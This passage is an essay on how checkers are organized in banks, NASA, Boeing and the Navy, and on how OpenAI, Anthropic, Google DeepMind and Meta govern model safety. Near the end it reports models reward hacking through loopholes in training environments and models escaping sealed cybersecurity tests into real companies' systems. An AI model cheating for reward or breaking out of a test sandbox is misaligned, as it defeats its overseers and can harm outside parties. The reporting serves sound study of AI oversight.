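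This advice is sensible for a risk manager who wants to keep being invited to meetings. But a risk manager whose seat depends on being useful to the executives has a reason to hold back some bad news, and canceling a meeting loses a chance to mention an odd result that might turn out to be important. A guaranteed seat removes the pressure to be useful but can't make anyone listen, so a company would do well to give that seat to someone the executives respect.

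One insurer in the study had its own crisis before the global one. People had warned about its offshore business beforehand, but others overrode them. The company changed its chief executive and later centralized its controls, with a manual of what staff could and could not do. At a bank, the central risk department could block new products, and did so often enough to annoy their developers. Both groups were guessing about products that did not exist yet, and the risk managers were more pessimistic.

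Another bank tried having two chief risk officers in Britain. The additional one ran a small oversight team that reported directly to the board and had more distance from the local chief executive. The team included people with front-line business experience. The bank had difficulty persuading its regulator to accept the arrangement. For an AI developer, the arrangement is attractive because one officer could work with the engineers on safeguards while the other told the board whether the safeguards were good enough. But it would cost more, and the engineers would have another set of questions to answer.

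The investment bank that Zhivitskaya observed kept a single chief risk officer but changed the reporting line. Before the crisis, the officer reported only to the head of a business. Afterward, the officer reported to the chief executive, who also chaired the board, and separately to the risk committee, which the bank had to consult about the officer's pay. This made the officer more independent, but Zhivitskaya cautions that all the units in a firm ultimately report to the chief executive, so their independence "may not be as real as it looks".

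Risk managers also get the business to listen by offering it something it wants. In Kaplan and Mikes's *Risk Management*, the offer is that good risk management adds value by letting a firm take on riskier projects. The insurer's manager wanted to rename the lines of defense "lines of opportunity" for much the same reason. This may be the best way to win over a trader, since a better-understood risk is often more profitable. An evaluator who finds that a model should not be sold can't make such an offer, and so depends more on formal authority than a bank's risk manager does.

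### Reasons to keep the model

Most of the directors Zhivitskaya interviewed still accepted the three lines model. One called it "probably the least worst" available. Another imagined a bank in which a checker sat beside every employee and watched each transaction from start to finish. He thought it would be safe but expensive, and probably not a nice place to work.

Zhivitskaya argues that differences of opinion about a risk might go unnoticed if each line did not have to produce its own information. Because the lines have different objectives and report separately, the board can see when they disagree. On this view, the lines are useful even if they are not fully separate and their staff talk every day, as long as each gives the board its own account.

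She does not claim to have shown that the model is better than the alternatives. In their later article, Davies and Zhivitskaya repeat the objection that spreading responsibility for risk reduces accountability, and ask whether the system gives a false sense of security. They also note that firms' controls receive little outside validation. Power and colleagues are more critical, arguing that insisting on a sharp boundary between the first and second lines doesn't help firms with the conflicts that arise there. They would rather have companies watch for capture at that boundary than assume that defining it on paper prevents capture.

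A company can combine these positions by allowing a great deal of contact between engineers and risk staff, as Power and colleagues would in some cases, while still requiring separate reports. Separate reports are the part of the model that Zhivitskaya's argument supports, but they have to stay separate until they reach the board. If the head of research and the head of risk negotiate a joint paper, the directors will see a compromise and may never learn that the two disagreed.

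### Differences between banks and AI developers

Some of these findings should apply well to AI developers. Busy people in any industry neglect visits to other departments, and an AI developer's researchers will also know more about their work than the people who check it. But banks have two advantages that AI developers mostly lack.

Banks can express many of their risks as numbers. A bank can limit how much it lends to risky borrowers and set a lower figure as an early warning, so its risk department only has to watch for breaches. An AI developer can do this for a few things, such as the number of employees with access to a model's weights, but it has no comparable unit for how much a model would help a terrorist. The policing style of the insurer's headquarters would therefore suit the developer's security rules better than its tests for dangerous capabilities, where evaluators and builders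 need to discuss what the results mean.

Zhivitskaya reports that, after the financial crisis, managers at financial firms were acutely aware of the personal risks of hiding information from the board or from regulators, who could ask to see the board's papers. Fear of the regulator may partly explain why some directors felt adequately informed. A developer that copied a bank's committees and reporting lines but faced weaker supervision might get less candid reports.

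Much of what the interviews describe also takes time to develop. Hall and colleagues needed five years to study how risk managers became influential, and a company redrawing its organization chart won't find personal trust on it. A senior manager at one insurer told Power and colleagues that a previous employer had gone from centralized to decentralized and back within two years, until people lost track of where they were.

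## Inquiries into accidents and bank failures

Interviews with risk managers mostly describe routine work. After a disaster, investigators can use records that academics rarely see to establish what the people responsible for checking risks knew, and when. The lawyers who investigated Wells Fargo's sales scandal, for example, interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. Such inquiries can be used to test the arguments for both independence and integration, because some of the checkers worked separately from the people they checked and others worked among them.

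### How to read an inquiry

An inquiry can show that an arrangement was not enough to prevent a disaster, but not that it made disaster more likely, because nobody holds inquiries into companies where nothing happened. Suppose that 80 of 100 banks have separate risk departments and 5 percent of those 80 fail, while 10 percent of the other 20 fail. Investigators will then study six failures, four of them at banks with separate departments. A reader of the six reports might decide that separation doesn't work, although in this example it halves the risk.

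Investigators also judge with hindsight. For example, Wells Fargo's managers believed that leaving risk management to the business units had helped the bank through the 2008 financial crisis. After the sales scandal, the bank's directors blamed the same structure.

It also matters who commissions the inquiry. Committees of the banks' own directors oversaw the reports on Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that the Wells Fargo report largely left out the board's own role. That is a little harsh, since the directors listed three things they should have done better, but they gave far more space to the managers' mistakes. Similarly, *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that the Credit Suisse report does not mention a US rule requiring a unit's board or chief executive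 to review its quarterly risk reports.

### Wells Fargo's embedded risk officers

Wells Fargo's retail business, the Community Bank, set sales goals that its leaders expected only half of its regions to meet. Employees who fell short feared for their jobs, and thousands of them opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' authorization, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay regulators $185 million.

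Wells Fargo's Community Bank had its own risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, who reported primarily to the head of the business, Carrie Tolstedt, and only secondarily to the risk department at headquarters. The chief risk officer there, Michael Loughlin, could take a concern to the chief executive or the board but could not order the business to change anything. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes him as limited to trying "to cajole and persuade" Tolstedt.

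Loughlin suspected a problem early. In September 2012 he asked the Community Bank whether its goals led staff to sell products that customers didn't need, and got a presentation full of jargon. He also spoke at a meeting of regional managers, two of whom told him about the sales pressure. Tolstedt then told the executive who ran that region to stop talking to Loughlin.

The risk department did not even share what it knew. Its chief operational risk officer knew that the Community Bank fired about 1,000 people a year for improper sales, and considered this a low and stable number for such a large business. Loughlin learned the figure at a meeting in April 2014 and was surprised. A few months earlier, he had put sales practices on the board's list of significant risks. By February 2015, however, he was satisfied with the Community Bank's progress, and the department lowered the risk's rating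 from "high" to "medium".

The board's risk committee had asked how many people the Community Bank had fired for improper sales. In May 2015 it was told of 230, but the bank had fired 1,327 in 2014 alone. The directors concluded that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson had kept such numbers from them.

Internal audit was more independent, but its reviews were too narrow. The auditors tested the relevant controls and found most of them effective. They had access to information about the sales abuses but did not think it was their job to ask what caused them. An auditor under the White House accord could make the same mistake by checking only whether controls work as intended.

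In 2016 the bank moved 4,100 risk employees from the business units to the central risk organization, and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. But the directors saw the sales goals and the pressure to meet them as the root cause, rather than the structure. The bank abolished product sales goals in its branches, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports.

The scandal is strong evidence against letting a business head control the risk officer who is supposed to check the business, but weaker evidence against placing risk staff in the business at all. Regional leaders had complained for years that the goals were unrealistic, and a risk officer who worked among them but answered to Loughlin might have passed their complaints on.

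### Credit Suisse's separate risk department

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, Archegos, even though the bank had a separate risk department. Archegos, a firm that invested one former hedge fund manager's fortune, used the bank's financing to make large bets on a few stocks. Banks protect themselves in such deals by demanding margin, a deposit that covers losses if the client can't pay. In 2019, at Archegos's request, Credit Suisse cut the margin on one type of trade from an average of 20 percent to 7.5 percent. Archegos defaulted when the stocks fell in March 2021.

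Two teams at Credit Suisse monitored its client Archegos. A risk unit inside the business set margins and talked to Archegos regularly. The credit risk department, which was independent of the business, set limits on how much the bank could lose. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) traces how both teams responded as Archegos exceeded those limits. "Potential exposure" is an estimate of what the bank could lose if the client defaulted, and the stress test estimates the loss in a bad market.

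| Date | What the bank's measures showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure was more than 10 times the $20 million limit | Credit risk staff asked the business to confirm that it was comfortable with the margins, and it did |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure was more than 25 times the limit | Credit risk staff agreed to use a milder stress test |
| September 2020 | The milder test still showed nearly twice the $250 million limit | A senior committee discussed Archegos and set no deadline |
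| January–February 2021 | Credit risk staff downgraded Archegos's credit rating | The bank raised the two limits to $50 million and $500 million |
| March 2021 | Archegos's positions reached $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest comparable client | Both teams approved paying $2.4 billion of spare margin back to Archegos |

The bank had set its limits before Archegos broke them, so hindsight explains less here than it usually does when ignored warnings are found after a loss. The staff had a partial excuse, because in January 2020 the bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure, and both teams distrusted the new numbers. But Archegos was also failing the stress tests.

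In September 2020 a junior credit risk analyst warned a supervisor that "a salesperson learning the role" was running the business's risk unit. The unit's new head had in fact spent several years selling the bank's services to Archegos. The supervisor agreed, and the two raised the matter with the unit, which told them it was making progress. According to Credit Suisse, more senior risk staff did not support their junior colleagues with any urgency.

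The credit risk department even adopted the business's arguments. When it recommended a temporary exception for Archegos, it warned that a sudden increase in margin could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". It came to see the client as the business did, despite being a separate department. People usually worry about this kind of capture when checkers sit with the people they check, but separate reporting lines can't prevent it if everyone in the company believes that losing the client would be a disaster.

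Separation also divided information between the two risk teams. The business's risk unit knew about Archegos's day-to-day trading, while the credit risk department knew how much cash Archegos had and that Archegos held the same stocks through other banks. In February 2021 the head of the business's risk unit learned that the bank's usual rules for another part of Archegos's portfolio would require $3 billion more margin. The investigators found no evidence that he told the credit risk department. He had an analyst draft easier terms that would require about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored them.

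Credit Suisse lost $214 million on another client in 2020 and responded by creating the committee that discussed Archegos that September. The committee did not discuss Archegos again until March 2021, and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of the client until two days before the bank declared a default.

The investigators found no lack of controls and considered the risks "conspicuous", so instead of more separation they recommended that the bank hire experienced risk managers and "treat limits as limits". The bank set strict deadlines for correcting breaches and fired people from the business and the risk department. Its chief executive conceded that the bank had lost experienced people in the first and second lines, but told Fortune (2021) that this was not the main cause.

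Credit Suisse had one team close to the business and another apart from it, a combination that many people would recommend. But the two checks were not independent in the engineering sense. Fear of losing Archegos as a client weakened both, much as one accident cut all three of the DC-10's hydraulic lines.

### The British commission's remedy

Critics of the three lines model often quote *Changing banking for good* (2013), the report of the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. Parliament set up the commission in 2012 after banks were caught rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The report concluded that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" and that much of it had become a box-ticking exercise, in which people followed procedures without using judgment.

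The critics quote the commission's remedy less often. It wanted the lines to be more separate:

- The bank could not dismiss or punish the heads of risk, compliance or internal audit without the agreement of the non-executive directors.
- A named non-executive director would be personally responsible for protecting the independence of each of the three.
- Risk and compliance staff would help to judge the performance of front-line staff. The commission warned against the reverse, which some banks allowed.

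Even a compliance officer who reports to the board may hesitate to annoy a trader who will comment on the officer's work at the end of the year.

The commission asked for integration to be handled carefully but did not ask for a ban. It warned that compliance staff who help develop a product may find it harder to check that product later, and that front-line staff may feel less responsible for risks if compliance staff share the work.

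The commission also doubted that reorganization would be enough. Senior bankers had escaped blame by saying that they didn't know what their staff were doing, or that everyone had taken the decision together. It called the second excuse the "Murder on the Orient Express defence". It therefore recommended assigning every key responsibility to a named senior person, whom regulators could punish. The government accepted this recommendation, according to NIESR's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*.

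Neither a separate risk team nor an embedded one can make an executive act on a warning, which is a reason to hold executives personally responsible. But the commission inferred its recommendations from testimony about what had gone wrong. It did not compare banks that protected their risk officers with banks that did not, so the recommendations are informed judgments that it had not tested.

Australian banks have tried giving risk staff more power. After an inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia criticized the "weakened voice of risk", the bank gave its second line responsibility for approving or accepting risks. Other institutions gave the chief risk officer a formal right to take disagreements to the board's risk committee. *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?* (2019), a commentary by the consultancy Rhizome, describes both changes but does not report whether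 they reduced losses.

### Four weaknesses and a fourth line

Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, drew four weaknesses from past bank failures.

Front-line staff are responsible for managing risks but earn their bonuses from revenue. At the Swiss bank UBS, traders built up large positions in American mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and reports to top management understated the size of the exposure.

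The second weakness is that risk staff may formally report to the board but deal with senior managers every day, and gradually adopt the managers' views.

Risk staff may also lack the skill to challenge what they hear. At the French bank Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel hid unauthorized bets for more than a year. The back office and risk departments noticed irregularities and questioned him several times, but he lied and nobody pressed him hard enough. These staff were separate from the trader, but they couldn't tell that his explanations were false. Someone who had worked on a trading desk might have, which favors integration, or at least hiring former traders.

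The last weakness is that internal auditors may audit the wrong things or report too late. UBS's auditors examined the critical mortgage desk and found weaknesses in its controls, but took months to finish their report.

Arndorfer and Minto propose treating external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line, which would exchange information regularly with the internal auditors. Outsiders can help when a company's leaders are the problem. In *Three lines of defence — is it the right model?*, Turner (2022) doubts that any version of the three lines could have corrected Wells Fargo's leaders, because the staff in all three lines ultimately worked for them.

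But supervisors and external auditors already existed before the financial crisis. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that auditors had failed to expose the risks banks were taking, and that regulators had mistaken compliance with narrow rules for prudence. The proposal depends on better communication among people who had each missed the danger. Arndorfer and Minto admit that sharing more information could backfire if it makes the people involved behave worse. Turner reports another objection, that a company should not need a regulator to keep it within the limits it has set for itself.

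### NASA's safety offices

In *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* (1990), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the groups that regulated safety at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. The agency's internal safety staff depended on NASA's managers for money, people and authority, so managers could weaken them without overruling them. An outside advisory panel had more freedom to criticize, but it relied on NASA for its information. Vaughan saw this as part of a general problem in which outsiders have trouble discovering what is wrong and insiders struggle to do anything about it.

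On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Managers overruled them. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion.

The commission recommended a safety office that was independent of the shuttle program and had direct authority over safety throughout NASA. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA instead created a headquarters office in July 1986 whose head had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere. The safety offices at the space centers, where the work took place, continued to get most of their money from the programs they checked. In 1990 government auditors concluded that NASA still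 "did not have an independent and effective safety organization" and suggested funding it centrally, but NASA never did so.

In 1999 another review team reported that the safety organization was still not independent enough. In 2002 a task force found that nobody independent could halt a mission, and proposed giving a safety office one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven astronauts. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers who assessed the damage during the flight wanted pictures of the wing, but the managers in charge decided they didn't need any. The safety staff, who might have backed the engineers, were silent.

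Independence would not have been enough, because the engineers had little direct contact with the managers running the mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this the most compelling reason for the poor communication about the damage. Neither the engineers, who had the relevant knowledge, nor the safety staff, who had the formal duty to object, had much influence over the decision.

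The board therefore asked for both kinds of change. It recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide whether to waive them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said one board member, quoted by Warwick. The board also wanted a safety organization with authority at every level, and a program office that better integrated the parts of the shuttle. Leveson drew a similar lesson from the accident.

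Of the cases in these inquiries, the two NASA accidents come closest to testing independence as a remedy. A defender of independence can say that NASA never tried it, because the programs kept control of the money. A skeptic can answer that NASA had 17 years and several reminders, and that a remedy this hard to carry out may not be worth much. The same dispute exists in banking. FMSB acknowledges that, after repeated efforts to improve the three lines model, people still periodically saw it as badly designed, badly implemented or both.

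### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. These employees act on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers. The advantage is that they know the aircraft much better than a visiting official would.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. In 2020, a House of Representatives committee described an early simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. The FAA also did not fully understand how powerful the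 software had become during development.

Congress kept the system, but a law it passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people who represent it and allows fines for managers who interfere with their work. Boeing's board had already recommended in 2019 that engineers throughout the company report to the chief engineer rather than to the heads of the business units. Both remedies left the experts working on the aircraft but tried to reduce the power that managers with deadlines had over them.

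Amodei's embedded evaluators would have one advantage over Boeing's representatives, since they would have an outside employer to return to.

### Which parts were missing

The table sorts the main cases by what the checkers lacked.

| Case | Missing from independence | Missing from integration | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| British banks | Status, and protection for pay and careers | Not the commission's concern; it feared too much involvement | Heads of risk, compliance and audit whom only the non-executive directors can remove |
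| Wells Fargo | A reporting line outside the business, and authority for the chief risk officer | Contact between headquarters and the branches | No product sales goals in branches; risk staff moved to the center |
| Credit Suisse | Willingness to enforce limits | Shared information between the two risk teams | Experienced risk managers and deadlines for correcting breaches |
| Challenger | Budget and authority | A safety representative in the launch discussion | A headquarters safety office |
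| Columbia | Budget, and power to halt a flight | Direct contact between engineers and mission managers | A technical authority and better integration |
| 737 MAX | Protection for careers | The regulator's knowledge of the design | FAA approval of its representatives; engineers who report to the chief engineer |

In each of the five individual disasters, somebody close to the work had seen the danger: Wells Fargo's regional leaders, an analyst at Credit Suisse, the booster engineers, the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, and Boeing's test pilot. Their knowledge did not reach anyone both able and willing to act on it, which counts against the argument that checkers fail mainly because they know too little.

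Still, investigators look for people whose warnings were ignored, and almost any large organization has some. If Credit Suisse's analysts had worried just as much about twenty clients who never defaulted, their warning about Archegos would seem less remarkable. An AI developer could run a fairer test by investigating a few of its successful product releases as thoroughly as a failed one and counting the ignored warnings in each.

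The cases are more reliable as evidence of what is not enough. A separate department can yield to pressure, as at Credit Suisse, and so can experts inside the business, as at Wells Fargo and Boeing. Financial and career incentives come up in nearly all the cases, whether or not the people checking the work were placed alongside those doing it.

### Separate authority with technical knowledge

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also looked at organizations that had mostly avoided disaster. One was SUBSAFE, a US Navy program that keeps submarines from flooding. The Navy started it two months after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963.

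Under SUBSAFE, the people responsible for cost and schedule do not control technical requirements. To depart from a requirement, a program manager needs approval from both the technical authority that owns it and a separate organization that verifies compliance. SUBSAFE also has some protection from budget pressure. At NASA, by contrast, the shuttle program controlled both the engineering and the safety work, and could waive requirements more easily.

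The Navy's nuclear propulsion program, Naval Reactors, goes further in giving authority to people with technical knowledge. The engineers who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, so safety is not only the job of a separate oversight office. Senior headquarters staff regularly take jobs in the field to keep their knowledge current. The director serves for at least eight years, which makes it harder to replace a director who causes delays. Leaders ask for dissenting opinions, and if nobody offers any, management has to examine the proposal critically itself.

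The Navy told Congress in 2003 that it had lost only one submarine since SUBSAFE began, the Scorpion in 1968, and that the Scorpion had not been certified under the program. By the same year, naval reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The reactor record rules out a high accident rate but not a moderate one, because a program that averaged one accident every 5,500 reactor-years would have a better than one-in-three chance of having none over that period.

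The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks whether rockets are ready to carry US Air Force payloads. It has its own laboratories and engineers, starts work while the Air Force is still setting the design requirements, and reviews each flight afterward. Rockets that went through this process failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The board credited the process with significantly reducing engineering errors. The Air Force may also have chosen more proven rockets or spent more on each one, which could explain some of the gap.

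These organizations differ from NASA in many ways besides structure. The board chose them because they had done well, so it would have left out a company with the same structure and a worse record. Even so, they show that checkers can be independent of the schedule and still understand the design.

Under the Navy's rule, each lowered pass mark at the hypothetical AI company would have needed two approvals, one from engineers who understood the safeguard but had no launch deadline to meet, and one from the people who verify compliance. A developer could adopt this rule without relocating any staff.

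Copying the rest would be harder. The Navy's requirements for what a hull valve must withstand stay much the same for years, but an AI developer's technical authority would have to revise its requirements for almost every new model. That takes engineers as good as those who build the models. The research teams will want to hire the same people, and can usually offer them more interesting work.

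## How AI developers have organized safety

If an AI developer copied the Navy, a manager with a launch deadline could not waive a safety requirement alone. The largest developers have partly described who tests their models, who gives advice and who decides on a release. Executives generally make that decision. The published documents describe what a company intends to do but contain little about who sets evaluators' bonuses or can cut their budget, so outsiders have to place each group in one of the three lines by the work it does.

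### OpenAI

In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, OpenAI assigned a Preparedness team to research, test, monitor and forecast severe risks and to report regularly to a Safety Advisory Group. In the April 2025 version, this group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.

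The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved its safety concerns.

The Preparedness team does second-line work when it tests a model for release. The Safety Advisory Group is second-line too, because it advises and challenges but belongs to management. The executives who accept or reject its advice own the risk, which puts them in the first line. None of these groups is a third line. The board committee is outside management, but a third line would report to it.

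Unlike internal auditors, the committee can hold up a launch. It will find that power hard to use if it hears about a model only from the advisers and the executives, because, as Aghion and Tirole argue, uninformed superiors tend to defer to better-informed subordinates.

OpenAI's directors have an unusual legal duty to consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone when they make safety and security decisions. This duty is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they let OpenAI restructure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, considers it the most important. The duty does not give directors any more information for making these decisions.

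The arrangement may already be changing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate section on who is responsible for managing risk, which the EU code also covers. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). After an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. Someone at OpenAI can therefore stop expensive work for safety reasons, though in this case it happened only after an incident that the company had to explain in public.

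### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, requires a "Risk Report" on the company's models every three to six months. It goes through four steps:

1. Staff experts assess the risks and write the report.
2. Other employees look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
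4. They send the decision, the report and the employees' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects a majority of the directors.

The board and the trust therefore normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. The executives need their approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. But the directors receive the employees' comments with the finished report, so they can see where staff disagreed. Zhivitskaya's research suggests that this information is quite valuable.

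The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about training and release, ensures the policy has enough resources, interprets it when it is unclear, and receives complaints that someone has broken it. The role still combines first- and second-line work, as it did in the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored. Staff can also complain anonymously to an executive who does not report to the officer, which partly compensates for this overlap. A director must be among those who can receive complaints about the officer.

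The policy's governance section mentions neither an internal audit team nor Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for flaws in the company's own safety evidence. The section commits the company to a regular internal review of how well it follows the policy, but doesn't specify who will do the review.

About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside reviewer to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. Much like an auditor under IEC 61508, the reviewer assesses procedure, "not substantive outcomes", and so could notice a missed deadline but would have no reason to look for weaknesses in a safety filter.

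In an earlier self-review, reported in October 2024, Anthropic found that it had completed a round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that all of these lapses posed minimal risk (Anthropic, 2026). That may be right, but management was judging its own lapses. The missing techniques are more worrying than the delay, because a test without them may make a dangerous model look safe.

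The trust gives Anthropic's outside reviewers some independence. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve any external reviewer Anthropic selects. This partly resembles the system in Gujarat, where plants had no say in who audited them, but Anthropic still proposes the candidates.

Without such a request, the policy requires an external review only when two conditions hold. The report must cover a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that has dramatically sped up AI progress, and the published version must omit so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, by which time the executives have already decided. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

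In February 2026, Anthropic also rewrote its safety policy in a way that leaves auditors fewer firm commitments to check. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised particular safeguards regardless of what other developers did. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. It now publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it does not treat the goals as firm commitments.

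### Google DeepMind and Meta

At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review approves the release of new models. A separate AGI Futures Council brings together Google's senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Google's yearly report on responsible AI (Google, 2026). Directors who sit with managers may learn more than those who only read briefing papers, but they may also hear about a disagreement only after the managers have settled it among themselves.

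In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement overall but calls the governance section "thin". It objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

Meta updated its framework the same month and published it with a safety report on its Muse Spark model, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. It describes how Meta measures these risks and decides how to develop and release a model safely. The teams building the model, risk specialists, or both could carry out this process, so which line of defense it belongs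 to depends on who runs it and who rewards them.

The table sorts the main bodies at the other three companies.

| Body | What it does | Line |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness team | Tests models and reports to the Safety Advisory Group | Second, when it tests for a release |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | Second |
| OpenAI's leadership | Approves or rejects the recommendations | First |
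| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees decisions and can delay a release | Board |
| Anthropic's staff experts | Assess risks and write the Risk Report | First or second, depending on whether they built what they assess |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves releases and oversees the policy | First and second |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives Risk Reports and approves outside reviewers | Alongside the board |
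| Google DeepMind's Launch Review | Approves releases | First |
| Google's AGI Futures Council | Brings managers and directors together | Partly management, partly board |

None of the bodies in the table is a third line. Schuett found in 2022 that big technology companies have internal auditors, and Google and Meta are large enough to have them, but these auditors may review a company's accounts and data centers without reviewing how it tests AI models.

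### Safety teams that companies dissolved

Both sides of the argument about independence cite cases in which a company broke up a safety team. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other research groups. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating them more deeply across its research to help it achieve its safety goals.

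Leike gave a different account in posts explaining the resignation, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the share it had been promised.

These accounts can both be true. OpenAI may have sincerely believed that safety researchers would do more good in other teams, and may also have given them too few resources when they had their own. If so, the case is poor evidence against separate teams, because this team, like NASA's safety offices, did not control its budget. It is also poor evidence for integration, because moving people into other teams does not give them more influence there.

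OpenAI's Superalignment team mostly did research on future systems, and inventing safeguards is first-line work. The Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, which judge releases, were separate and remained after Superalignment ended. It is therefore not quite right to describe the change as the loss of a check on releases, as people sometimes do. OpenAI did lose a group that had been promised a budget and whose leaders were senior enough to object when they didn't receive it.

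OpenAI kept reorganizing. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, left to work on AI policy from outside, partly because it is hard to be impartial about an organization while working in it. In February 2026 OpenAI also broke up its small Mission Alignment team, which explained the company's mission to staff and the public. It described the change as routine and moved the members to similar work elsewhere in the company. None of these teams was an auditor, but Hall and colleagues found that risk managers build influence through personal connections, and reorganizations break some of those connections.

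Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of the staff joined the group building generative AI products, and the others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible AI across the company and that the change would help it meet future needs. Supporters of integration would expect the staff to gain influence by working alongside the product engineers.

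The separate team had little influence to begin with. Business Insider had reported that layoffs earlier that year left it "a shell of a team", and that its proposals had to go through long negotiations with other departments before anyone acted on them. A defender of independence could answer that Meta had itself caused the weakness for which it dissolved the team. Judging whether the staff did better afterward would require knowing how often they changed or delayed a product before and after the move, and how much computing power their work received.

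In 2026 Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This is a more convincing way to make safety everybody's job than dissolving a safety team, because the people who build the products had to complete the assigned work. However, Anthropic itself set the criteria and judged whether teams had met them.

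Anthropic also changed how it checks its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. By spring 2026 its engineers were producing them faster than the company could vet them, and some contained loopholes that let a model earn rewards by cheating. In April the company stopped all changes for about a month, asked the people who had built each environment to test and repair it, and had a quality team rebuild the review process. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated them only after they were repaired.

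This combines the two approaches well. The builders repaired the environments, and each one needed a new certification before the company could train on it again. The weak point was the reviewers who ruled on warnings from automated monitors. In some cases, they dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in training. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. Someone other than the original reviewer could also recheck a random sample of the dismissals, as the engineering colleges rechecked auditors' readings in Gujarat.

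### Safety tests that broke into real companies

In its efforts that spring, Anthropic largely overlooked the safety tests themselves. To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators set it a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it must break into a computer and find a hidden piece of information. They switch off some of the usual safeguards so they can see everything the model can do. This is reasonable only if the model cannot reach any real computers.

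On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them:

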